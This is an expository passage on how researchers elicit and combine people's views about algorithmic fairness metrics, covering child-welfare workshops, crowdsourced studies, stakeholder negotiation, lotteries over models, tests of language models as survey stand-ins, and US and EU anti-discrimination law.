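Asking people which metric a model should meet assumes that an organisation should use the model. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a paper on the limits of preference elicitation, raises this objection in its title. Cheng and colleagues let participants decline to compare two cases but did not count a refusal as a vote against the tool.

Four researchers from that study later helped ask the broader question in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The team, which worked independently of any child welfare agency, held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom the system had affected. After a ten-minute explanation of predictive models, participants discussed what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the models' advantages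 and drawbacks, and how workers should intervene. Each participant then proposed at least four changes to the models or to child welfare itself.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed that these models would, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many participants thought agencies punish families instead of supporting them, and that the models would bring more poor, Black and Brown families under surveillance. Some argued that the data measured the agency's conduct more than the parents'. For example, six earlier cases might mean the agency had failed to help a family six times.

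None of the usual group metrics would address these complaints. A model can satisfy equalized odds, with the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, and still wrongly flag many families for investigations that harm them. Participants instead suggested smaller caseloads, better training, changes to reporting laws, and giving money directly to families. Some wanted to use data to evaluate agencies instead of families, or software to advise teachers and other mandatory reporters when *not* to report a family.

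The workshops do not show how common these views are. The researchers recruited partly through an organisation for affected parents that also trains advocates, and few former foster children took part. Still, the criticism came from caseworkers as well as parents. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models at all.

One reply is that larger reforms take time. A participant who worked in licensing at a human services department thought the models could remove some subjective bias from daily decisions "in the meantime", and agencies have defended the models similarly. Rejecting a model also leaves decisions to the people and procedures already in place, and 26 of the workshop participants did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions. Many opponents of the models still proposed safeguards in case agencies kept using them, including strict limits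 on their use, regular checks for racial bias and more control for affected families.

Stapleton and colleagues also acknowledge a practical weakness in their approach. Because they worked independently of the agencies, they could ask whether the models should exist, but the agencies had no reason to listen. Researchers who work with an agency may have more influence over a tool, though usually only over choices the agency is willing to discuss.

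The reply justifies asking about metrics when a tool is already in use and will stay in use, as in Allegheny County. But an agency can't treat the answers as consent, because someone can prefer equalized odds to statistical parity and still oppose the tool. Before a tool is in use, people may be able to stop it. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. An agency that wants to know whether people accept a tool has to ask them directly, before asking them to choose a metric.

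## Inferring which definition people hold from their judgments

Someone who could not choose a fairness metric from a list may still object consistently to certain decisions. A researcher can look for the definition that best fits those objections, but must first decide which definitions to consider and how someone who holds each one would answer.

### Ten people and two algorithms

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to infer people's definitions of fairness from their judgments. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred people judged algorithms that predict reoffending, and 100 judged algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcomes of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms.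 Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

The researchers considered four definitions: statistical parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal false negative rates. They had 9,262 possible questions to choose from. In simulations, identifying a person's definition took at least 600 randomly chosen questions, so the researchers used an adaptive method, EC², that needed about 20.

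The method begins by giving each of the four definitions a probability of 25%. For each possible next question, it calculates how each answer would change these probabilities, then selects the question with the highest expected sum of squared probabilities. That sum is 0.25 when all four definitions are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so the method favours questions that are likely to single out one definition.

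### What one answer shows

Suppose groups A and B have five defendants each, and two in each group reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags one reoffender in group A, and both reoffenders plus one other person in group B. Algorithm 2 flags one reoffender and one other person in group A, and only the two reoffenders in group B. Each algorithm makes two mistakes. A participant says that algorithm 1 is more discriminatory.

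| Definition | Algorithm 1, A and B | Algorithm 2, A and B | Chance of this answer | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (share flagged) | 20% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 53% | 27.8% |
| Equal accuracy (share of errors) | 20% and 20% | 40% and 0% | 38% | 19.8% |
| Predictive parity (errors among those flagged) | 0% and 33% | 50% and 0% | 50% | 26.2% |
| Equal false negative rates | 50% and 0% | 50% and 0% | 50% | 26.2% |

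To get the last column, the method multiplies each definition's 25% by the chance that someone who holds it would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Those chances come from the generalized entropy index described earlier, applied to the groups' rates. If the index is E<sub>1</sub> for algorithm 1 and E<sub>2</sub> for algorithm 2, then:

P(picks algorithm 1) = e<sup>E<sub>1</sub></sup>/(e<sup>E<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>E<sub>2</sub></sup>)

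For statistical parity, the index is 0.125 for algorithm 1 and 0 for algorithm 2, which gives 53%.

One answer changes the probability of each definition only slightly, because the formula allows for people often giving answers that don't fit the definition they hold. With two groups, the index cannot exceed 0.5, which gives people at most a 62% chance of choosing the answer that fits their definition. If the answer that fits statistical parity had a 62% chance under that definition and a 50% chance under the others on every question, 12 such answers would raise the probability of statistical parity from 25% to over 80%. With four groups, formed by combining race and sex, the index can reach 1.5, the maximum chance rises to 82%, and six answers would be enough.

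The formula can also misidentify which definition a person holds. Under predictive parity, algorithm 2 has a gap of 50 percentage points and algorithm 1 a gap of 33, so someone who compares gaps would call algorithm 2 worse. But the index depends on ratios, and it is the same for both algorithms because one group's rate is zero in each. Srivastava and colleagues describe their formula as one reasonable choice among many.

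### The match with statistical parity

Statistical parity fitted most participants' judgments in both the criminal justice and medical scenarios. The researchers had predicted that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine. The table shows the share of participants for whom one definition reached a probability above 80%. The last two columns come from a later run, with 50 people per scenario, that replaced statistical parity with two other definitions.

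| Definition | Crime | Cancer | Crime, later run | Cancer, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal false positive rates | Not offered | Not offered | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false omission rates (errors among those not flagged) | Not offered | Not offered | 0% | 0% |
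| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

The researchers take the large share of participants who matched no definition in the later run as support for statistical parity. But the other half did match a definition, and with high confidence. In the cancer scenario, 28% matched equal accuracy, compared with 3% when statistical parity was available. A high probability therefore only means that a definition fits better than the others on the list. The main experiment also left out equal false positive rates, which were central to the COMPAS dispute.

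Statistical parity may also have fitted so well because the two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equality. In a separate survey, participants chose between a model that was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, one with 90% and 92%, and one with 86% for both. They put more weight on accuracy when the stakes were higher, as in predicting cancer rather than flu symptoms. The equal model was less accurate than the other two for women as well as men, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

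### Dividing a loan between two people

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, tested rules for individuals. Two people each ask for $50,000 to start a business, and a loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. Participants saw the applicants' repayment rates and rated three decisions from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). For rates of 70% and 40%, the decisions were:

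| Decision | Applicant with 70% | Applicant with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All to the better applicant | $50,000 | $0 |
| Equal split | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Split in proportion to repayment rates | $31,818 | $18,182 |

The first study did not mention race. Its 200 participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for all four pairs of repayment rates, which ranged from 55% and 50% to 90% and 10%. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, except when the rates were very far apart.

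In a second study, 1,800 other participants learned that one applicant was white and the other Black. The proportional split again did best overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

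"How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?" reports how people rated three ways of dividing loan money between two applicants: giving it all to the one with the better repayment rate, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to their repayment rates. It concludes that people favour "calibrated fairness", which allocates resources in proportion to merit and is different from the calibration of scores. The ratings are weaker evidence about the other two definitions, because someone could hold either one and still like the proportional split best. The rule against favouring a worse applicant allows all three decisions, and the rule that similar people deserve similar treatment allows the proportional split under a suitable similarity metric. The proportional split may also have appealed as a compromise, since it lies between the other two options. Most lenders approve or refuse each application,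 which rules out this compromise.

### Choosing between imperfect models

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) had 502 Mechanical Turk workers each compare two models for granting bail. The four properties studied were accuracy, false positives (people wrongly denied bail), the share granted bail, and whether the model used race. Each model was equal on one property and unequal on another, so preferring equality on one meant accepting inequality on the other. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants but granted bail to 65% of one group and 41% of the other. The alternative granted bail to 53% of both groups but wrongly denied it to 45% of one and 24% of the other.

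When participants chose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, 54% to 57% preferred equal false positive rates and 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy. When the alternative was granting bail to equal shares of each group (statistical parity), 47% preferred equal false positive rates and 16% preferred statistical parity if the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, but there was no clear preference if they disadvantaged Black defendants. In the nine of the experiment's 12 versions without a clear preference, at least 24% of participants preferred each option.

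These results seem to contradict the earlier finding about statistical parity. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the earlier display made statistical parity easier to see. Participants could check it just by counting the positive predictions in each group, but to check error rates they also had to compare every prediction with the true outcome, count the mistakes and work out each group's rate. The bail study instead showed the rates as bar charts.

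A small test by Srivastava and colleagues gives this explanation some support. They gave 20 people per scenario a version of the task that calculated the gaps for them. Statistical parity still fitted 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only nine of the 20 in the cancer scenario, compared with 73% in the main experiment. Nine out of 20 is less than half, although the researchers say that a majority still matched.

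The studies also asked different questions. One asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while the bail study asked separately about bias and fairness. In the bail study, 39% of participants rated at least one model as little or not at all biased but also little or not at all fair, in some cases because its error rates were equal but high. A question about discrimination may not capture that objection.

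### When people know that groups differ

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation. The study surveyed 85 people about a hospital system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Some questions gave the accuracy of a model trained on each race separately, and others gave the amount of training data for each race. In one example, the separate models were right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

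When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants rated systems with equal accuracy highest. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, participants on average gave the highest rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead was statistically significant over the system that averaged the two accuracies, but less certain over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy.

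Participants' choices also depended on the likely cause of the difference. When the race with more training data had the more accurate model, participants did not significantly favour any system. They more clearly favoured keeping the difference when that race had the less accurate model, so that a shortage of data could not explain it. They seem to have found a gap more acceptable when it came from the difficulty of the task.

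People may therefore start from equality and accept a difference once they have a reason for it. The participants who judged ten imaginary people got no explanation for any difference between groups, and most of their answers fitted statistical parity. The loan participants knew each applicant's repayment rate and accepted unequal loans that reflected those rates. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' child-welfare interviews, many people who opposed statistical parity expected base rates to differ.

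The bail study fits this account less well, because its charts gave no reason for the differences either. The trade-offs it attached to each kind of equality may explain its results better. The medical study does not test statistical parity directly, because it equalised accuracy rather than the share of positive predictions. A researcher could test the account by asking the same questions with and without each group's base rate and an explanation for it.

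Tong and colleagues also raise the possibility of anchoring, in which people judge a result by its distance from the first figure they saw. This could explain why participants often rated a system with 88% accuracy for both races as less fair than one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, even though the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Alternatively, they may have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B.

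### What the inference can miss

One way to avoid a short list of definitions is to learn a formula from a larger family. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) use a family based on equality of opportunity:

F(u ∣ c, d) = F(u ∣ c′, d)

Here, d is what a person deserves, u is how much the decision benefits them, and c and c′ are circumstances that should not matter, such as race. The formula requires equally deserving people to have the same distribution of benefits, F, whatever their circumstances. Equalized odds is the special case where the true outcome determines what people deserve and the prediction determines the benefit.

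The researchers asked each participant 55 questions, mostly about which of two defendants deserved leniency more or would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. Besides the true and predicted outcomes, participants considered race, gender, age and criminal history, which the standard definitions do not use to judge what someone deserves. Even this larger family covers only outcomes, so it cannot represent the views of someone who objects to the process, such as the participants in Luo and colleagues' 2026 study who wrote rules about which features a model may use.

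Framing can change people's answers, whichever definitions a researcher considers. In *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Dasch, Rice and colleagues criticise the labels in the bail study. "Accuracy" is abstract and positive, while "mistakenly denied bail" describes a concrete loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Relabelling accuracy as an error rate might have weakened the preference for equal false positive rates. The same criticism applies to the comparison with statistical parity, which the study labelled "probability of bail".

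The samples are another weakness, because these studies mostly surveyed people the systems did not affect. In the study of ten imaginary people, no participant had a personal stake in the choice, and 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. Statistical parity fit the judgments of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, but with only about 40 conservatives across both scenarios, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The medical study recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning and kept only 85 of the 380 who started. It excluded people whose answers to repeated questions differed too much, so it cannot show how consistent people usually are.

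Personal experience seems to affect fairness judgments. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and experience with bail decisions significantly influenced which features people thought a bail algorithm could fairly use. The definition that fits defendants' judgments might therefore differ from the one that fits online workers' judgments.

A definition can fit people's judgments well and still be wrong. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) points out that studies of this kind are presented as descriptive but assume that people are good judges of fairness. Yaghini and colleagues say they do not recommend using crowdsourcing to settle moral dilemmas.

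### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply and without tiring, which makes it an appealing substitute for human respondents. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution on a related problem, dividing goods. They used existing answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Depending on the version, participants said whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap it for another pirate's. The researchers gave language models the same questions in the same order.

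The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning were no better. Phi-4, a small model, matched best at 67%, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, reached 61%. The models agreed with people most on very small or very large shares, where people agreed with one another.

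The models were also stricter than people. They nearly always accepted a division in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share. When a division met only weaker standards, people accepted it about half the time, but most models accepted it much less often, and the models with advanced reasoning almost never did. A researcher who relied on these models would conclude that people hold a more demanding standard than they do.

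Framing affected models and people differently. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether the share was acceptable, but only 31% when the test was whether they were willing to swap. The effect was reversed for the model DeepSeek-R1, at 25% and 46%. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had somewhat better results when it used models to repeat an experiment on how accurate people think news headlines are. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects, but they did not reliably reproduce their size or how much they varied between groups.

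Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some questions mainly by copying the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swapping. The researchers suspect the dataset was too small. A model that learns only the most common answer is a poor substitute for a survey, because it leaves out the disagreement the survey is meant to measure.

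The test covered only people's judgments of their own shares, and the human answers came mostly from the US and Canada. Models might do better when judging classifiers as outsiders, but a researcher would need human answers to the same questions to find out. For now, models are more useful for trying out a questionnaire before people see it than for replacing people's answers.

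## Combining the views of people who disagree

Elicitation usually produces a different standard for each person, but a lender needs one policy for everybody. It can average people's weights, hold a vote, look for a model that meets everyone's minimum requirements, protect whoever would be least satisfied, or ask the stakeholders to negotiate. These methods can lead to different models, even when applied to the same set of answers.

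### Three stakeholders, three models

Suppose the lender adds a middle option to the two loan models. All three treat group A identically. In group B, the original approves 16 repayers and 16 non-repayers, the middle model approves 14 and 8, and the strict model approves 12 and 3. Their error rates are 20%, 17% and 15.5%, and the gaps between the groups' true positive rates are 0, 10 and 20 percentage points. Each stakeholder scores a model by this cost, where lower is better:

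(1 − λ) × error rate + λ × gap

| Stakeholder | λ | Original | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 0.05 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Compliance officer | 0.10 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| Borrowers' group | 0.50 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 17.8 |
| Average cost | 0.22 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Largest shortfall from anyone's favourite | | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7.8 |

The strict model wins a vote by two to one, while averaging the weights selects the middle model. A rule that protects the least satisfied party selects the original model, because the lender loses 3.3 points under the original, while the borrowers' group would lose 3.5 under the middle model.

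The vote does not measure how much the borrowers' group dislikes the strict model. The other two rules do, but they rely on a point of cost meaning the same to everyone. The protective rule would select the middle model if it compared each model's highest raw cost instead of its largest shortfall.

Setting minimum requirements avoids these comparisons. If the lender accepts an error rate of up to 18% and the borrowers' group accepts a gap of up to 12 points, only the middle model qualifies. But one demanding stakeholder can rule out every option. Shah also showed, for changes to scores, that meeting several standards at once can require far greater sacrifices than meeting any one of them.

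### How 17 people negotiated

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) studied negotiation over fairness metrics for a credit model in *EARN Fairness*. EARN stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate. In a one-hour individual session, software explained eight metrics, and each participant ranked their three favourites, stated how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gave their reasons. In a one-hour team session, participants reviewed the definitions together and negotiated a choice that every member had to approve. The researchers did not intervene in the discussion.

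The 18 participants were aged 18 to 47 and had no AI background. They assessed whether a model trained on the German Credit data was fair by age, gender and foreign-worker status. Nine put individual fairness first, seven chose a group metric applied to subgroups such as young women, and two chose a group metric applied to whole groups. Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. Two people tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first place and are counted under both. Equal opportunity and equalized odds received one first choice each, and statistical parity received none.

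Half the participants favoured individual fairness, but a points system would have put a group metric, conditional statistical parity, first. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Supporters of individual fairness split their points between the last two metrics, which total 44.

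The researchers formed three teams of six, placing people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the team session.

The first team used majority votes to narrow the list, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. A supporter of counterfactual fairness argued that equalising groups could favour one of two people with the same income. A supporter of conditional statistical parity worried about equity across society. The team agreed to apply conditional statistical parity to subgroups first, then use counterfactual fairness to review cases when somebody complained. The member whose first choice was consistency had to give it up. Another member thought that metric's idea of "neighbours" would need too much explaining.

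The members of the second team presented their favourite metrics, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested grouping people by conditional statistical parity and checking individual fairness within those groups. This was a concession, because that member had earlier objected to conditional statistical parity on the grounds that features such as employment can depend on age. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness for the individual check and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

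In the third team's debate, two of the five members present did much of the arguing. Three members backed counterfactual fairness and two backed conditional statistical parity. Supporters of counterfactual fairness argued that the team should first make sure age, gender and foreign-worker status could not change a decision, and then consider qualifications such as employment. The other side accepted this, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity for subgroups second. Attendance may have affected the order. The absent member had ranked conditional statistical parity first, and one of the three supporters of counterfactual fairness had not originally listed it among their favourites.

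All three teams ended with a combination of metrics, which is natural when everyone must approve the result and members give nothing up by adding a metric. The model gave almost no weight to the three sensitive attributes, so it would probably have passed the study's simple version of counterfactual fairness anyway. The teams agreed on metrics and their order, but the study does not report any shared thresholds. Members' individual limits for group gaps ranged from 0% to 30%. The teams also did not have to give up any accuracy. A private vote afterwards could have shown whether the members who stopped arguing had been persuaded.

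### Comparing what each party gains

The teams negotiated over formulas without seeing how each would affect applicants. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) propose showing stakeholders these effects first. They calculate one utility, or measure of benefit, for the decision-maker (such as expected profit) and another for the people in each group. They calculate a third for a "social planner", an imagined regulator who judges how benefits are distributed. An egalitarian planner minimises the differences between groups' average benefits, while a Rawlsian planner (after the philosopher John Rawls) maximises the average benefit of the worst-off group.

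This approach can reverse a judgment based on error rates. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a refusal 0 and a default −1. Group B's average benefit is then 0 under the original loan model, 0.06 under the middle one and 0.09 under the strict one. Group A's is 0.30 under all three, so both planners prefer the strict model, even though it has the widest gap in true positive rates. If a default is worth only −0.1, group B's averages are 0.144, 0.132 and 0.117, and both planners prefer the original model.

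The egalitarian and Rawlsian planners disagree when a policy can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off, which satisfies the egalitarian but doesn't help the worst-off group. On the German Credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that policies with separate rules for each group could do well by the Rawlsian standard while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Eliminating the difference between groups left the lender with less than 75% of that maximum.

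Stakeholders would look at all the efficient policies and decide together which to use. The proposal does not specify how they should decide, and the researchers chose the utilities in their experiments themselves. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute such utilities. In the example, one such utility, the borrower's cost of default, determined which model was best.

### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

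Stakeholders can also approve or reject concrete proposals. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) uses these yes-or-no answers to look for a lottery, which here means sending each applicant to one of several models at random.

Suppose the lender accepts an average error rate of up to 18%, and the borrowers' group now accepts a gap of up to 8 points. No single model meets both limits. But if the lender sends 25% of applicants to the original model and 75% to the middle one, the average error rate is 17.75% and the gap is 7.5 points, so both parties accept.

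The algorithm starts without these limits, but it can find the borrowers' limit by presenting them with different mixtures of the two models. They accept mixtures with 50% and 25% of the original model but reject one with 12.5%, so their limit is between 12.5% and 25%. Further questions narrow it down to 20%. With more models, a few such searches are enough to describe every mixture a stakeholder would accept.

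To ask fewer questions, the algorithm proposes a mixture and runs these searches only for a stakeholder who rejects it. It then proposes another mixture that respects all the limits found so far, and repeats this until everyone accepts or the limits rule out every mixture. In one of Choo and colleagues' examples, each of three options is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all the stakeholders accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% of the options.

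The method assumes that stakeholders give exact answers and care only about averages. Someone who believes that identical applicants should get the same decision might reject any lottery, even though it gives those applicants the same chance. Averages can also hide unfairness, because mixing a model that favours group A with one that favours group B could eliminate the overall gap while each model still discriminates.

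When no mixture satisfies everyone, the lender needs another rule. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, minimise the number of stakeholders who reject the result. In a second paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), they minimise the size of the violations:

V = [(1/n) × Σ v<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>]<sup>1/p</sup>

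Here v<sub>i</sub> is how far the mixture lies beyond stakeholder i's limit, and n is the number of stakeholders. With p = 1, V is the average violation. As p grows, V approaches the largest violation, so the rule gives more weight to the least satisfied stakeholder. The method measures v<sub>i</sub> as a distance between mixtures because yes-or-no answers do not show how much a violation matters to someone.

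Suppose the borrowers' group lowers its limit to 5 points, and the compliance officer shares the lender's 18% limit on errors. If the lender mixes only the original and middle models, the borrowers' group wants at least half of applicants to go to the original, while the lender and the compliance officer accept at most a third.

| Rule | Share sent to the original | Error rate | Gap (points) | Who rejects it |
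|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest rejections | Anything up to 1/3 | 17% to 18% | 6.7 to 10 | Borrowers' group |
| Smallest average violation | 1/3 | 18% | 6.7 | Borrowers' group |
| Smallest maximum violation | 5/12 | 18.25% | 5.8 | All three |

The first rule treats a gap of 6.7 points and a gap of 10 as equally good, because the borrowers' group rejects both. The last rule spreads the violation so evenly that it meets nobody's limit. That may be a reasonable compromise between preferences, but it would be a poor one if the limits were legal requirements.

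### Who takes part, and whether it matters

Whoever draws up the list of stakeholders can determine the result. In the example with three loan models, leaving out the borrowers' group lowers the average λ to 0.075, which selects the strict model. Adding a second borrowers' group with the same views raises it to 0.29, which selects the original model. The omission is realistic, since the Kiva workshops on fairness included employees but no borrowers.

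Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more options, a method that always consults the same people can guarantee nothing to anyone else, no matter how many questions those people answer. Choosing people at random provides a guarantee, and the sample needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a mixture based on a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than 10 rejections above the best possible mixture. However, a random sample of 20 applicants would include, on average, only one member of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, even if that group has the most to lose.

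Stakeholders may also exaggerate their preferences. If the borrowers' group claims a λ of 1, the average rises to 0.38, which selects the group's favourite, the original model. Even if the other two stakeholders respond by claiming 0, the average is 0.33 and the original still wins. A majority vote among these three models resists this tactic. The models run from lenient to strict, and each stakeholder likes a model less the further it is from their favourite, so the middle stakeholder's choice wins however extreme the others claim to be.

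Minimum requirements also encourage bluffing. In the first lottery example, the borrowers' group would accept sending as little as 20% of applicants to the original, and the lender would accept up to a third. The group can get the smallest gap the lender will accept by claiming to need a third, but if it claims to need half, agreement becomes impossible.

Negotiation favors people who are confident, well informed or able to walk away. The EARN participants were all potential applicants, so the study does not show what happens when an applicant who needs a loan negotiates with a bank's lawyer. The metrics were already hard to understand, and eight participants found the software mentally demanding. Asking people privately first, as the study did, at least records what they thought before anyone pressured them.

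A lender can also consult people and still do what it had already planned. Three reasonable rules selected three different models, so a lender that chooses the rule after seeing the answers could justify any of the three models. The lender would be more credible if it committed in advance to a list of participants, a rule for combining their answers and a set of models it was willing to use, then published the result. Without such a commitment, participants cannot tell whether their answers had any effect.

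### What the law allows

Stakeholders may agree on a model that the lender cannot lawfully use. The middle and strict models hold group B to a higher threshold than group A. If the groups are races or sexes, this is different treatment because of group membership, known as disparate treatment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on these grounds, regardless of how many stakeholders vote for the model. A lower threshold for a disadvantaged group raises the same legal problem.

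US regulators have also long recognised disparate impact, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect a protected group. This liability gave lenders a legal reason to measure gaps in approval rates. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau also restricted special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups and so gave them a lawful way to treat groups differently in some cases. NCLC, which opposes the changes, says they practically end such programs at for-profit lenders.

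Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that such claims effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The 80% benchmark for approval rates comes from federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

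The courts may still reverse the change to the credit rules. Two organisations, represented by NCLC and others, sued over it in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to its *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Meanwhile, US lenders have less legal pressure to close gaps between groups, and they still cannot freely use separate thresholds to close them.

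The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits less favourable treatment because of ethnic origin in access to goods and services. It also prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Member states may adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage, but this does not give private lenders a general right to set thresholds by ethnicity. Statistical accuracy is not always a defence. In the *Test-Achats* case in 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

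A lender can still use elicited weights to choose among models that apply one rule to everyone, but it will have fewer good options. Gupta and colleagues scored the range of trade-offs available on the German Credit data from 0 to 1. For an egalitarian planner, randomised policies scored 0.96 with separate rules for each group and 0.31 with a shared rule. For a Rawlsian planner, the scores were 0.97 and 0.80. The legal restriction to a shared rule therefore lowers the score much less if stakeholders want to help the worst-off group than if they want equal benefits.
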